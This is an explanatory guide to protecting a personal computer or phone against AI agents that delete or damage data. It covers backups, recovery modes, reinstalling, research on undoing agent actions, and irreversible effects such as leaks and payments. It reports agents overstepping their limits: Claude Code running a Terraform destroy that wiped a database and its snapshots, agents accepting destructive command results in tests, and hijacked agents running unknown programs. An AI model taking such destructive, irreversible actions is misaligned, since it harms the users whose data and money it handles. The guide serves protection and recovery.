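A backup protects against an agent only if the agent can't delete or overwrite it. A developer named Grigorev relied on snapshots of his website's database as backups. Claude Code ran a "destroy" operation in Terraform, a tool that creates and removes online services according to a written description. Tom's Hardware reports that the operation deleted both the database, which held two and a half years of records, and the snapshots. Amazon's support staff helped restore the data in about a day. PocketOS lost its backups in much the same way, and its hosting company also recovered the data.

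No support team holds a spare copy of the disk on Anna's desk. If she leaves it plugged in, an agent running with her rights can probably delete what's on it. She has a few ways to prevent that:

- Unplug the disk after each backup, and don't run the agent while it's connected.
- Alternate between two disks, so that one is always disconnected.
- Use an online backup service that keeps deleted files for at least a month, with a password that isn't saved on the laptop. She should also check that the backup program on the laptop can't delete old copies without that password.

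The device's owner can test whether the backup is safe from the agent by putting a worthless file in it and asking the agent to delete that file. If the file disappears, the backup isn't safe.

The backup also needs to keep old versions. Some programs keep only a copy of the current files, so if an agent overwrites a document on Monday and Anna notices on Friday, the damaged version will have replaced the good one in the backup on Monday night.

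### How much work is lost and how long a restore takes

Suppose Anna's Mac takes a snapshot every hour, on the hour, and she makes an external backup at 2 a.m. An agent deletes her home folder at 4:40 p.m. The newest snapshot is 40 minutes old, so she loses at most 40 minutes of work. If the snapshots are gone too, she has to restore from the external backup, which is 14 hours and 40 minutes old, and loses everything she did that day.

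She can lose the work she has done since the last copy, which is up to an hour of work with the snapshots and up to 24 hours with the backup alone. If she skips the Saturday and Sunday backups, she can lose nearly three days of work to damage late on Sunday night.

Copying 700 gigabytes back at 100 megabytes a second takes 7,000 seconds, or just under two hours. A folder with many small files will take longer, because the disk has to handle each one separately. Restoring the same 700 gigabytes from an online backup would take about fifteen and a half hours over a connection of 100 megabits (12.5 megabytes) a second. Anna should therefore start with the folders she needs that day.

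### Recovery modes

A recovery mode is a minimal, separate system that a device can start from so that the user can repair or restore the main one. It's useful when the device won't start, the main system keeps crashing, or the user wants to restore a whole disk. A user who has lost only a photo folder doesn't need it.

On Windows, the user can open the recovery environment by holding Shift while clicking Restart. Windows also opens it automatically after several failed starts. Startup Repair tries to fix whatever stops Windows from loading. System Restore returns system files and settings to an earlier point, but doesn't restore personal documents. "Reset this PC" reinstalls Windows, and its "Keep my files" option keeps the documents still on the disk but removes most installed programs.

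On a Mac with an Apple chip, the owner shuts it down and then holds the power button until the startup options appear. On older Macs with Intel chips, she holds Command and R during startup. She can then repair the disk, restore from a Time Machine backup, or reinstall macOS. Reinstalling normally keeps her files unless she erases the disk first.

An agent that only taps and types on a phone is unlikely to damage its operating system, so the owner should first look for deleted items in the affected app's bin and use recovery mode only if the phone won't start. An iPhone in recovery mode has to be connected to a computer, which offers "Update" or "Restore". "Update" reinstalls iOS and tries to keep the owner's data, while "Restore" erases the phone. On Android, the buttons and menus for recovery mode vary by manufacturer, but the menu usually includes a factory reset, which also erases the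 phone.

A recovery mode can replace system files because they are mostly the same in every copy of a given version of Windows or macOS, and the device can get them from a hidden part of the disk or from the manufacturer. Neither source has Anna's photos, so replacing them requires a copy. Reinstalling the system also writes many gigabytes to the disk, which may overwrite deleted files that a specialist could still have recovered.

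### When to reinstall everything

A full reinstall, which erases the disk, is justified if the user can no longer trust the system. This can happen when an attacker may have hijacked the agent and the agent then ran unknown programs. The misuse reports that Zhong and colleagues collected include attacks that gave an outsider lasting access to the machine. A reinstall is also justified if the agent had administrator rights and its log doesn't account for what it changed, or if the system still won't start after a repair.

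If an agent with ordinary user rights deletes a home folder by mistake, that alone doesn't justify reinstalling the operating system, which would take most of a day and wouldn't bring back any files. If the user only suspects that the agent left something behind in their account, such as a scheduled job or a changed settings file, a less drastic option is to create a new user account and move their documents there.

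Before erasing anything, the owner should copy the surviving files to an external disk. After erasing, she should restore documents from the backup but install fresh copies of programs and set them up by hand, because a backup made after the trouble began may contain the same scheduled job or altered setting.

### Research on undoing an agent's actions

Of the reports in which Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user got the files back, 40 per cent involved permanent loss of some or all of the files. Recovery was easy in 31 per cent and took substantial effort in 29 per cent. People are more likely to complain publicly about a loss they can't repair, so the true share of permanent losses is probably lower.

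YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes for the user's review, also lets the agent undo them itself. Its developers tested this on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a code formatter also deleted documentation. After each command, the agent, Claude Code, received a list of the files that had changed and could restore an earlier state.

With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and undid the damage in 8 of the 11 projects. In the other three it accepted the damage as normal, for example when a deployment script deleted the source folder, but the user could still reject the changes. Without YoloFS, Claude Code allowed the damage in ten projects and asked the user first in the other. The projects had at most 41 lines of code, so the damage was easier to spot than it would be in a real project.

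Recovery methods differ a good deal in what they cost while nothing is going wrong:

- *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes a system that copies the whole workspace before a risky step. It undid all 20 failures in a test, but installing a software package took 6.51 seconds instead of 4.69, mostly because the system had to copy 250 megabytes. At that speed, copying a 700-gigabyte home folder would add about 85 minutes to each risky step.
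- YoloFS stores only the files that change. Reading and writing a large file was within 2 per cent of normal speed. It runs only on Linux.
- *Cordon* (2026) also holds an agent's changes aside and does most of the work before anything fails. Undoing them then took a median of 4.17 milliseconds over 15 trials.

Some systems restore the agent's memory along with the files, so that the agent doesn't continue with a record of changes that no longer exist. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent choose an earlier point to return to when it gets stuck, then gives it a summary of what it tried. On 82 engineering tasks, agents with this ability finished more tasks than agents that carried on from the damaged state or started again from scratch. This was true for both models tested, GPT-5.4 and its smaller version. But the agent has to recognise that something is wrong, and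 the system restores only the workspace.

Agents that operate the screen have fewer ways to undo damage. The system in *PrecogUI* (2026) recovers by pressing Back, Close or Home, or by returning to a checkpoint. The agent then resumed its task successfully in 69.7 to 73.1 per cent of the runs that needed recovery. The tests didn't cover making purchases or sending messages, and an agent can resume its task while some of the changes it made in the app remain.

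Undoing the last change can undo the wrong one if someone else has made a change since the agent did. In one test by Waghmare and Sufi, an agent saved a version in Git, a colleague saved another, and the standard command for undoing the agent's version instead removed the colleague's from the project's current history. In another test, which closed a browser tab with an unsaved draft, reopening the tab restored plain text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three restored text from an editor with formatting. A user can't assume an undo command will work until she has tried it in the same situation.

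Few researchers have worked on restoring a device after an agent has damaged it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to undo what an agent had done, and that even fewer offered a way to undo effects outside the system.

### What no restore can undo

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring something exactly. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person restoring it must have the right to put it back, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. A good backup meets the first condition and usually the second, but it can't ensure the third. For instance, a user can delete a message from a chat, but the people who have read it still know what it said.

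They also classified 536 tools that agents can use, 203 of which change something. They rated 115 of those 203 (57 per cent) as irreversible in their broadest use. The labels are drafts. Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI model's help, agreed with only 75, and rated most of the others more severely.

For effects like these, the user can only limit the consequences:

- After a leaked key, she can replace it and check the account's log for use by someone else. This doesn't recover anything that a stranger has already copied.
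- After a mistaken message, she can send a correction quickly.
- After a payment, she can ask the bank or the seller to reverse it. They may refuse, and a refund may not cover what the mistake cost her.
- After a leak of private photos or medical records, she can ask whoever has them to delete them, and warn anyone else they concern. She can't confirm that every copy is gone.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can make it repeat an action that affected something outside the device. Suppose an agent pays an invoice, makes a mistake in the next step, and is restored to its state before the payment. The money has left the account, but the agent's restored memory has no record of the payment, so it may pay again. Before letting a restored agent continue, the user should compare its log with her sent messages and bank account, and tell it what it has already done. For payments, she is safer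 withdrawing the agent's access and finishing the job herself.
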